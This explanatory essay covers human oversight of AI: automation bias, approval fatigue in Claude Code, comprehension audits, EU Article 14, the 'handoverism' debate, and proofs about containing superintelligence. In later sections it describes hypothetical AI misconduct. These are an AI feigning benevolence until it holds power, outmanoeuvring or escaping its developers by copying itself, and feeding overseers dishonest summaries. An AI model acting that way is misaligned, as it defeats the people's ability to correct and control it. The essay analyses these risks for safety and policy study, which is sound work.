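Expertise gives reviewers only some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The fake AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses real tools cause.

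### Losing the skill to check

People acquire that expertise by doing the work that the AI takes over. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI did not make the developers significantly faster on average, and it left them worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, which are the skills a person needs to review code written by AI. The experiments tested people learning something new, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly an expert forgets.

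*The Institutional Window* (2026) models that decline. Let *h* be the share of cases that a person works through actively, and π the AI's failure rate. The person gains φ in skill from each AI failure they work through and loses γ on each case they leave to the machine. Skill holds steady when φπ*h* = γ(1 − *h*), so the smallest share that preserves it is

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose a reviewer gains twenty times as much skill from working through a case where the AI fails as they lose from passively accepting a case. To maintain that skill, they must work through 50% of cases if the AI fails 5% of the time, and 98% if it fails 0.1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* puts the share for radiologists at more than 90%, which would leave very little for the AI to do.

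These high figures assume that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist surely learns something from studying a scan that the AI also read correctly. If such a case teaches half as much as a failure, the required share in the example drops to about 9% at either error rate. *The Institutional Window* correctly notes that a better AI still requires more practice under this assumption, but the difference becomes too small to matter. Nobody has established which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer determines whether the amount of practice needed to keep human skill is modest or impossible.

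The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that professionals regularly practise without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. All airlines have to pay for this kind of practice, but competitive pressure would push a company to stop if it were the only one paying.

### How people supervise AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents provide the best data on what reviewers do at work. Anthropic designed its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop paying close attention.

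Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run commands. Most of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped checking. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated classifier that reviews commands in place of the user blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

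Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers may have been more careless than ordinary users because they had no project of their own to lose. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so low stakes can't explain why vigilance fell as it went on. Users were also much more critical when the agent presented a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. People apparently still exercise judgement when they have a view on the question.

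People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

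Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, people with expert knowledge of the task were more likely to rescue it. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. These interruptions show that people notice when the work is going badly, but they are weak evidence that anyone would notice a dangerous action in work that seemed to be going well.

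Experienced users therefore supervise differently, and they supervise individual actions less. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

### More code than anyone can read

Even a diligent and skilled reviewer can run out of time. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written research will overwhelm human overseers well before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. If nobody understands the code that trains a model, a flaw in that code can pass into the finished model, where it may be impossible to detect and is hard to remove.

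Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to see whether reviewers were keeping up. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Another person still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. Multiplying the two trends suggests that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

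Reviewers would leave fewer comments if oversight were becoming nominal, with people still reviewing the code but paying less attention to it. They could also leave fewer comments while paying as much attention as before, because AI-written code may be wordier or because automated tools may now catch the trivial mistakes that people used to comment on.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly through "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting, similar to a thesis defence, at short notice. The staff would have to explain how the work was designed, what the code does and why they made their choices, but not the inner workings of the model, which nobody fully understands. They could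 use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one person present would have to be able to answer questions on each important point.

A team that failed an audit would have to pause the work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the team had fixed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release. These penalties would give a company a direct financial reason to keep its staff informed, which ordinary code review does not. No frontier company has tried this, though, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits. A team might also understand its code perfectly and still miss deliberate sabotage.

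### Whether checking less would be enough

Comprehension audits examine only a sample of the work, and many people would say that oversight in general needs only sampling, since factories don't test every light bulb. Sampling is an efficient way to find common problems. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

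Checking a random sample of actions suits mistakes that recur and can be undone, but not rare disasters. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, reviewers would have to check about 460,000 random actions for a 99% chance of seeing a catastrophic one. By then, several others would probably have gone through unchecked, and the harm might be irreversible. A leaked medical record can't be recalled the way a factory recalls a bad batch of bulbs.

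A better version of the objection is that people should check only the critical decisions. Anthropic estimated in its February study that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing one action in 125 would be far less tiring than reviewing them all. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests people do better with a few meaningful choices than with hundreds of trivial ones.

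Concentrating on critical decisions is probably the best use of human reviewers' attention, especially with planted errors to keep them alert. But no person could pick out the critical decisions from millions of actions, so human oversight would depend on an automated filter, and therefore on whether people can trust AI to judge other AI. In Anthropic's study, Claude did this classification. Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to something irreversible. Nor would a shorter queue be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

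### What Article 14 can fix

Laws can require real oversight, but they may not prevent nominal oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The rules will also not cover many agents. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that writes research code for a frontier company would normally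 meet none of these conditions.

Where Article 14 applies, it deals best with reviewers' lack of information and authority, since a company can build a clear display and a stop button. It does much less to ensure that reviewers have the time, motivation and skill to check. It sets no limit on how many outputs one person may have to review, so a hospital could probably comply by giving a trained radiologist a working override, even if that radiologist had to review three hundred scans a day. It also doesn't make checking worth the reviewer's effort. Awareness of automation bias is useful, but in the experiments people improved when they had quick feedback, which Article 14 does not guarantee.

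The World Economic Forum article also argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they still have the skill to tell when they should. It proposes that regulators require reviewers to show that they can override the system competently, not just that they are present. Hospitals could test this with planted errors, and laboratories could use comprehension audits. Unlike a signature on an approval form, these tests would at least reveal when oversight existed in name only.

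## Handing over control on purpose

Some people think a superintelligence should make a society's highest decisions, such as what the laws say, who pays which taxes and whether to go to war, once people have good reason to trust it. By November 2026, people in the AI industry were calling this belief "handoverism". Reviewers who stop checking an AI's work, by contrast, have rarely decided that it should be in charge.

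In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that once superintelligence existed, he could see no option for humanity but to live under an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

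### What counts as a handover

Everyone who uses an AI agent lets it decide something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives the example of his own programming agent. A hospital that lets an agent choose its glove supplier has only delegated a task, because it still sets the aim and can cancel the order. If a county let an AI decide which hospitals to close, and no court, council or election could reverse the decision, that would be a small handover.

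A convinced supporter of handover would want the transfer even without rivals, unlike the trading firm that dropped its approval rule to keep up with competitors. The man Teslo spoke to falls between the two because he would accept rule by AI only because he thinks nobody can prevent superintelligence. The vocabulary is also confusing, because some people use "handoff", Pistillo and colleagues' word for delegating AI research, to mean the transfer of a whole society's decisions.

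Critics sometimes confuse handover with successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests. Teslo's main example of successionism is Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Elon Musk has also used the image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Teslo, Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Teslo has also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she doesn't think the position is common.

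A successionist has to show that what AI would do with the future is worth more than human survival. A supporter of handover puts human interests first and thinks AI would look after them better than people do. Evidence that AI would harm people therefore counts directly against handover, but it might not change a successionist's mind.

### The case for letting an AI govern

Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. As Michael Parekh (2026) summarises his position in *AI*, people should keep putting their own interests first, but aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander calls this plausible and rejects successionism.

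1. A government exists to serve its people, so people should judge it by how well it serves them.
2. A sufficiently capable and benevolent AI would serve them better than any human government.
3. People could establish that an AI was benevolent before giving it power.
4. People should therefore let such an AI govern.

According to the first premise, government is like surgery, in which a patient wants the best surgeon rather than a part in the operation. This has some appeal to anyone who has lived under a corrupt or incompetent government, and most people who have ever lived had little say in how their rulers behaved anyway.

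Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, describes the usual argument for the second premise. Supporters say that if AI proves to be better than every human at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps immoral, for people to insist on staying in charge. Likewise, they say, people should drive much less, or not at all, if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

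The comparison works less well for government than for driving. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and crashes are easy to count, but citizens disagree about what a national budget should achieve. An AI might predict better than any minister how many lives a new hospital would save and how many jobs a subsidy would create, but those predictions wouldn't determine how to weigh lives against jobs.

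A supporter could answer that an AI would at least learn what people want far better than elections do, because it could interview every citizen about every item in the budget, while a voter only picks one party every few years. That would be a real improvement, but the AI would still need a rule for combining conflicting wishes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a short list of modest fairness conditions. This holds however intelligent the AI is, so somebody would still have to make the political choice of which rule to use.

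### Five ways to divide the power

Alexander compares five arrangements, which Parekh places on a scale that starts with today's human rule. Teslo finds it hard to get a concrete account of how a handover would work, and considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete one available. Alexander's names for his arrangements at least suggest how much control each would leave to people, and the table gives the most natural reading of those names.

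| Arrangement | What the AI would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Intervene when a human government breaks certain basic principles | Everyday government, within limits they could not change |
| President Claude | Run the executive, as a president does | Possibly a legislature, courts and elections |
| Parliament of Angels | Make the laws, with several AI systems debating them | Perhaps a say in which systems take part |
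| Night Watchman | Prevent violence and similar harms | Everything else, but no way to dismiss the watchman |
| God | Arrange the world as it sees fit | Whatever the AI chose to leave them |

The first name recalls Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians. "Night watchman" is an old term in political philosophy for a state that protects people from force and fraud and does little else.

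On this reading, human control depends more on the power to dismiss the AI than on the number of decisions it makes, so control doesn't simply shrink from one arrangement to the next. An AI president that voters can remove after four years is closer to a very powerful civil servant than to a ruler. People under a Night Watchman might run their own schools, taxes and businesses, while a Parliament of Angels could legislate on all of them. But a society that could dissolve the parliament would still have the last word, which it would not have under the watchman.

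Parekh and Teslo understand Alexander to favour the last arrangement. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests giving it the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Such an AI might conclude that people should govern themselves and leave them nearly alone, but nothing would oblige it to do so.

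### Whether government is only a service

Many people want to govern themselves even if somebody else would do it better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the question of handing control to AI to old arguments about autocracy. A central authority might decide more efficiently, but he does not think that would justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

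*Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) describes and answers a related objection that the columnist Ezra Klein made in *The New York Times* in October 2026. Klein imagines a button that would bring riches, new cures and freedom from drudgery, but leave people in a world they barely understand and no longer control. He doubts he would press it. Drawing on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, he argues that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. Klein's most vivid example is his father, a mathematician who saw OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon.

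Fondacaro replies that this is how AI looks to people at the top of the intellectual hierarchy, and that most people already live in a world others understand better than they do. That is a good answer to wounded pride, and a nurse may lose little when the best mathematician is a machine. But the nurse, who may know nothing about monetary policy, can help vote out the government that appointed the central bankers, and handing control to AI would take that power away from both the nurse and the mathematician.

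A better reply from supporters of handover is that a benevolent AI would know how much people value running their own affairs, and would serve that interest by leaving them plenty to decide. But they would decide only with the AI's permission. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. People who agree will object to even a very gentle AI ruler, though the objection may not move those who think freedom depends only on what others actually let them do.

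People also care about things other than self-determination. Few would keep it if that meant a nuclear war that an AI would certainly have prevented. The objection raises the standard that an AI government would have to meet. It rules out handover altogether only for people who would not trade self-determination for any gain in efficiency or security, a position Amodei has taken in his public statements.

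### Trust that people cannot take back

Alexander's case depends on people finding out beforehand whether an AI is benevolent, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. "To our own satisfaction" is a worrying test when the AI is better at persuasion than the people judging it. An AI that wanted power for its own purposes would have every reason to behave impeccably until it had that power. Whether weaker judges can catch a stronger system in this deception is mostly a technical question, and good enough methods do not yet exist.

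A mistake would matter less if people could take the power back. In Klein's parable they cannot, and there are at least two reasons to expect the same of a real handover. First, an AI that controlled the police, the courts and the money would give up power only if it was willing to. Second, even if it was willing, people might no longer know how to govern. A hospital that leaves its purchasing to an AI may end up with nobody who remembers how to buy gloves, and after thirty years under an AI, a country might have nobody who had ever run a finance ministry.

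Suppose, for illustration, that a future under a benevolent AI is worth 100, continued human rule is worth 80, and a future under an AI that only pretended to be benevolent is worth 0. If people are 90% sure that the AI is benevolent, handing over control immediately is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average, which is more than the 80 from continued human rule.

They could also wait and test it further. Suppose the extra tests would expose nine out of ten impostors and never reject a benevolent AI. People would then have a 90% chance of ending up with a benevolent AI, a 9% chance of exposing an impostor and continuing to govern themselves, and a 1% chance of letting an impostor through. The average is 90 + 0.09 × 80 = 97.2, so waiting is better as long as the delay itself lowers the average by less than 7.2.

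| How good the extra tests are | Value of handing over now | Value of testing first, before the cost of delay | Most that delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| They expose 90% of impostors | 90 | 97.2 | 7.2 |
| They expose 50% of impostors | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| They expose 10% of impostors | 90 | 90.8 | 0.8 |

A person could therefore accept Alexander's whole argument and still think handing over soon would be a mistake. But delay would also do harm, because people would die of diseases the AI could have cured. And if the tests are poor, waiting for their results gains almost nothing, because people can't rely on becoming much surer than 90%. They would then have to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of permanent misrule is acceptable at all.

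The result also depends heavily on valuing human rule at 80. The man at the laboratory believed that the realistic alternative to a benevolent AI was death, not a comfortable human democracy. If human rule in a world with superintelligence were worth only 20, a handover would look attractive even at 30% confidence. Supporters and opponents disagree in large part because they expect different things to happen if people keep control.

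### What the public would accept

Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity would consent to any of this. A small group of people in a few companies would build the AI and judge whether it was benevolent. Supporters could answer that nobody alive today consented to the American constitution either. But Americans can amend it, and have done so 27 times. A constitution that nobody could ever amend would need a much stronger mandate, and people not yet born could not give it one.

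A survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research comes closest to testing opinion directly. It asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. As Teslo (2026) summarizes the questions in *Building an unpopular world*, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. The survey also found that 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

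A majority opposed rule by AI on each of these questions. The size of the majority varied by up to nine percentage points, more than chance would normally produce in a sample of 2,000 (the margin of error is a little over two points), so the wording probably made some difference. Where the majority was 59%, some of the other 41% were presumably unsure rather than in favor of such a world, as 15% were unsure when the survey asked about a world without work.

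Teslo takes the results as a rejection of AI "gone right". She adds that, by the estimates of some people building AI, the public is running a 10% risk of extinction for a future it doesn't want. She is probably right about the general mood, but it is less certain that the respondents imagined AI going right. Someone who hears "run by superintelligent AI" may well picture a machine that nobody can trust, whatever the question says, so the survey can't separate people who would refuse even a perfectly benevolent AI from people who don't believe AI would be benevolent.

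In a second poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked how important it was for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults answered "extremely" or "very" important, including most Democrats and Republicans. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This is strong evidence that control matters to people, but the pollsters didn't ask what they would give up for it, and many people who say their privacy is important still give it up to use a free app.

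In late 2026, a handover in the United States would have gone against the wishes of most of the population. Opinion could change as people get used to AI that makes good decisions, but a supporter of handover who takes consent seriously would have to wait until it did.

### What company leaders have said

The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported on views inside Anthropic under a headline about surrendering human free will. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Mills also reported a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender "some" decision-making power. This is a much weaker claim, since anybody who uses a programming agent already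 does so.

Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thought the report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report.

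| Who | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees | Humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority | Unnamed people, in Mills's report |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI should stay under democratic control | His own post |
| Anthropic's spokesperson | Amodei has often advocated human control, and the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight | Statement to Axios |
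| Tom Brown, co-founder of Anthropic | Expects a "handoff" | An interview in 2025, according to Parekh |
| Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 | Denies and disavows handoverism | His own post, according to Mowshowitz |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | A gradual handover of society's future is a "terrible idea" | Public interview in November 2026 |
| Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta | "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" | His own post |

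Every leader in the table who has spoken about whether a handover would be good has opposed it. As Parekh describes it, Brown's remark is about what he expects to happen. The claim that many Anthropic employees favour handover comes from people readers can't identify or question. It may well be true, since it fits what Teslo heard in San Francisco. Parekh cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the view. The estimate is an informed impression from a few weeks of conversations, and it seems to include people who are merely resigned to a handover.

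Amodei's critics point to his earlier statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) writes that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mills lists several of Amodei's remarks. In February 2026 he said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

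Most of these remarks are about tasks, some of them extremely serious, so they are compatible with his denial. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with it. The passage describes an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered this as one possibility among others, and added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, used Anthropic's Claude Opus model to help compare the denial with Amodei's other public statements, and as far as he could tell they were consistent.

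Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they talk about human control without changing what they build. The accusation is self-serving, but it has some substance. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and a chief executive loses nothing by speaking against handover while most voters oppose it. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry about a political backlash. Their public statements are better evidence of what they are willing to defend in public than of what they would do with a superintelligence.

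### The belief that it will happen anyway

In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball worries less about people who want a handover than about people who no longer believe in an alternative. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI but writes that the views are his own. He first presented them in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry largely accepts a future in which machines run companies and governments, and that it does so because people think this is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

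Ball thinks people who expect AI to displace humans have overestimated how fast it will happen. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than has occurred. This is a fair point against anyone who expects power to pass to AI as soon as it becomes capable enough, but it concerns only the speed of the change. Jobs can survive for years after a machine could do them and then disappear in the next recession. Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

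Believing that a handover to AI is inevitable can also help bring it about. An engineer who is sure that AI will rule anyway has no reason to spend a career on keeping people in charge. Teslo has met people in the industry who would like some outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop by themselves. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that the organisations that bet on AI have been the successful ones, and they end up giving more of themselves to it whatever they originally set out to do. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues fear will gradually disempower people. The pressure makes a handover more likely but doesn't justify it, and a government strong enough to restrain all the competitors at once could relieve it.

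Ball most feels the lack of a positive vision of institutions in which people use AI to extend their own abilities. He urges people to choose such institutions over surrendering control. Critics can fairly ask how these institutions would survive competition with ones that surrender control.

### Mowshowitz's challenge and Barak's answer

Mowshowitz is not a supporter of handover, but as far as he can tell, every plan for living with superintelligence without one involves something worse or would soon fail. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want a handover, but these leaders have nothing better to offer, so they speak vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will find a solution.

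He has understandable reasons for finding the alternatives unstable. If the owners of superintelligent systems all keep people in charge of important decisions, any owner who stops doing so gains an advantage. A single authority that controlled all the systems could prevent this, but whoever headed it could use them to seize the state. AI systems could watch over both the owners and the authority, but if nobody could overrule those systems, people would still have handed over control.

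But a temporary arrangement can still be worth having. If one held for twenty years, people could use that time to learn how to verify an AI's aims, and they might then find an option that nobody can see today. Mowshowitz's exception isn't obviously stable either. A country or company that secretly broke a ban on superintelligence could gain enormously, and Mowshowitz has himself written that even a pause in AI development seems beyond what governments can manage. A ban does have one advantage over the other plans, because inspectors would have to outwit only people, not an existing superintelligence.

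Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, has proposed keeping people in control by having AI systems help them monitor and control other AI systems, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Developers would also keep aligned systems more capable than misaligned ones, and use that lead to stop any misaligned system from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Misaligned AI could then exist, much as criminals do, without being able to bring down society.

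Whether people can keep control depends on how fast AI systems improve compared with people's ability to monitor them. Suppose people can reliably monitor systems up to level 100 on some scale, and the best systems are now at 70. If the systems gain 25 points a year and monitoring gains 10, the systems will pass the limit of reliable monitoring after two years. If both gained 10 points a year, the margin of 30 would last. Barak thinks that on the current path people will fail and quickly lose control. According to Mowshowitz, his proposal would therefore need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

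Mowshowitz praises the proposal and says it illustrates his own point, because it amounts to gradually improving today's methods on a better trajectory and hoping for the best. That is a little harsh, because people could check Barak's condition that monitoring improve as fast as the systems it monitors, and a cap would let AI keep advancing wherever the condition held. But his monitors would also be AI systems, so people would need to know that the monitors were trustworthy, as they would before a handover. The advantage of his plan is that people could find out while they could still replace the monitors.

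## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

Under Barak's plan, people would rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, including some more capable than any person. The plan can work only if a weaker overseer can tell when a stronger system is wrong or is deceiving it. Some researchers think this is impossible, and a few have tried to prove it. Others are developing scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker judges, human or machine, supervise stronger systems. The impossibility proofs establish much less than their titles suggest, but the success rates researchers have measured for scalable oversight so far are much too low for overseeing a superintelligence.

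### A proof that containment is impossible

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published the final version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* in 2021. They ask whether any procedure could examine a program before it runs and reliably determine whether it will harm people. Their answer depends on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behaviour. The program would then run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run for ever, so the procedure would be wrong about it.

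Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from stopping to harm.

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker, which can take any program and its input and say correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program that is harmless by itself and add an instruction at the end that certainly harms people.
3. The combined program does harm if the original program stops. If the original never stops, the computer never reaches the harmful instruction.
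4. The harm checker would therefore reveal whether the original program stops. It could do this for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

In 1990, for example, someone could have written a program that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and opened the floodgates of a dam if it found one. To decide whether the program was dangerous, a checker would have had to solve a problem that mathematicians had been stuck on for about 350 years.

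To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the superintelligence would then be as hard as checking every possible program. They conclude that nobody could be certain of containing it.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem about the harm checker is correct, but it applies only to a checker that must be right about every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result does not rule out a procedure that answers for some programs. For example, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, so we now know that the program at the dam is harmless. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds only for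 arbitrary programs.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, argues that some programs can be checked even though no procedure can check every program. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write programs in a way that makes them easier to check. They have used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, to confirm that an entire operating system does what its designers specified.

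Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system when it would do harm and otherwise letting it act. An overseer could drop the second requirement and refuse to run any program it cannot prove safe. This would block many harmless programs, making the AI less useful but no more dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting which programs a superintelligence could run, but rejected the idea. They argue that people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that a system that takes in information about the whole world cannot be as limited as train-scheduling software. CSER replies that even an AI better than people at everything they routinely do would not have to run arbitrary programs. People could also, in principle, carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to work out for reasons that others can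 often understand.

CSER is right about the logic, but that does not make a superintelligence easy to check. Developers train today's AI models rather than writing them line by line to be checkable. The code also rarely contains an explicit instruction to do harm. For example, whether an agent does harm by cancelling an order for surgical gloves depends on how many patients arrive the following week. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and regards this as a serious source of risk.

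Even tiny programs can be hard to check. The 2016 draft of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* discusses a family of very simple machines with only five internal states. The longest-running one known to stop takes 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had yet proved that about 40 others would run forever. An international group of volunteers settled every case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This didn't require a general procedure for deciding whether any program stops, but it still took decades of work on machines far simpler than any AI.

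The proof therefore rules out certainty about every case, which people don't have about bridges or aircraft either. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate as small as anyone likes without reaching zero. The proof does not settle whether anyone can, in practice, achieve a low enough error rate for a superintelligence.

### Aguirre's three arguments

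Aguirre's *Control Inversion* concludes that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable in practice because it would outmanoeuvre people who tried to restrain it, it would be too fast and complex to direct even if it were friendly, and the people building it are under pressure not to restrain it properly.

Aguirre's argument about outmanoeuvring treats control as a contest with an opponent that is faster, more strategic and more capable, and that would win whatever constraints it started with. This assumes that the system resists, which a well-aligned one might not do. A strong enough starting position can also outweigh a large difference in ability. If the world's best chess program has only its king left and an ordinary club player still has a queen, the club player will win. AI developers also start with big advantages, because they can copy, test and retrain a system before it has any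 power. Unlike the player with a lone king, though, an AI that can earn money, recruit helpers or copy itself can improve its position. The argument is therefore much stronger for a system that has already escaped its developer's control than for one that the developer still controls.

To explain the difficulty with speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive slept for eight hours, the company would go through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. The newsletter Import AI describes how even well-meaning staff would find ways around an executive who was hardly ever available, until the company in effect ran itself.

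Slow institutions do control faster ones, though. Shareholders may meet only once a year, but they can replace the board, and a constitution can restrain a government for centuries without being rewritten. The executive could likewise set firm rules in advance and require the company to wait for the executive's decision on a few important matters. That would be expensive but possible. The greater difficulty is that the executive would know only what the staff chose to put in their summaries. Scalable oversight is an attempt to give the executive a way to tell whether those summaries are honest and complete.

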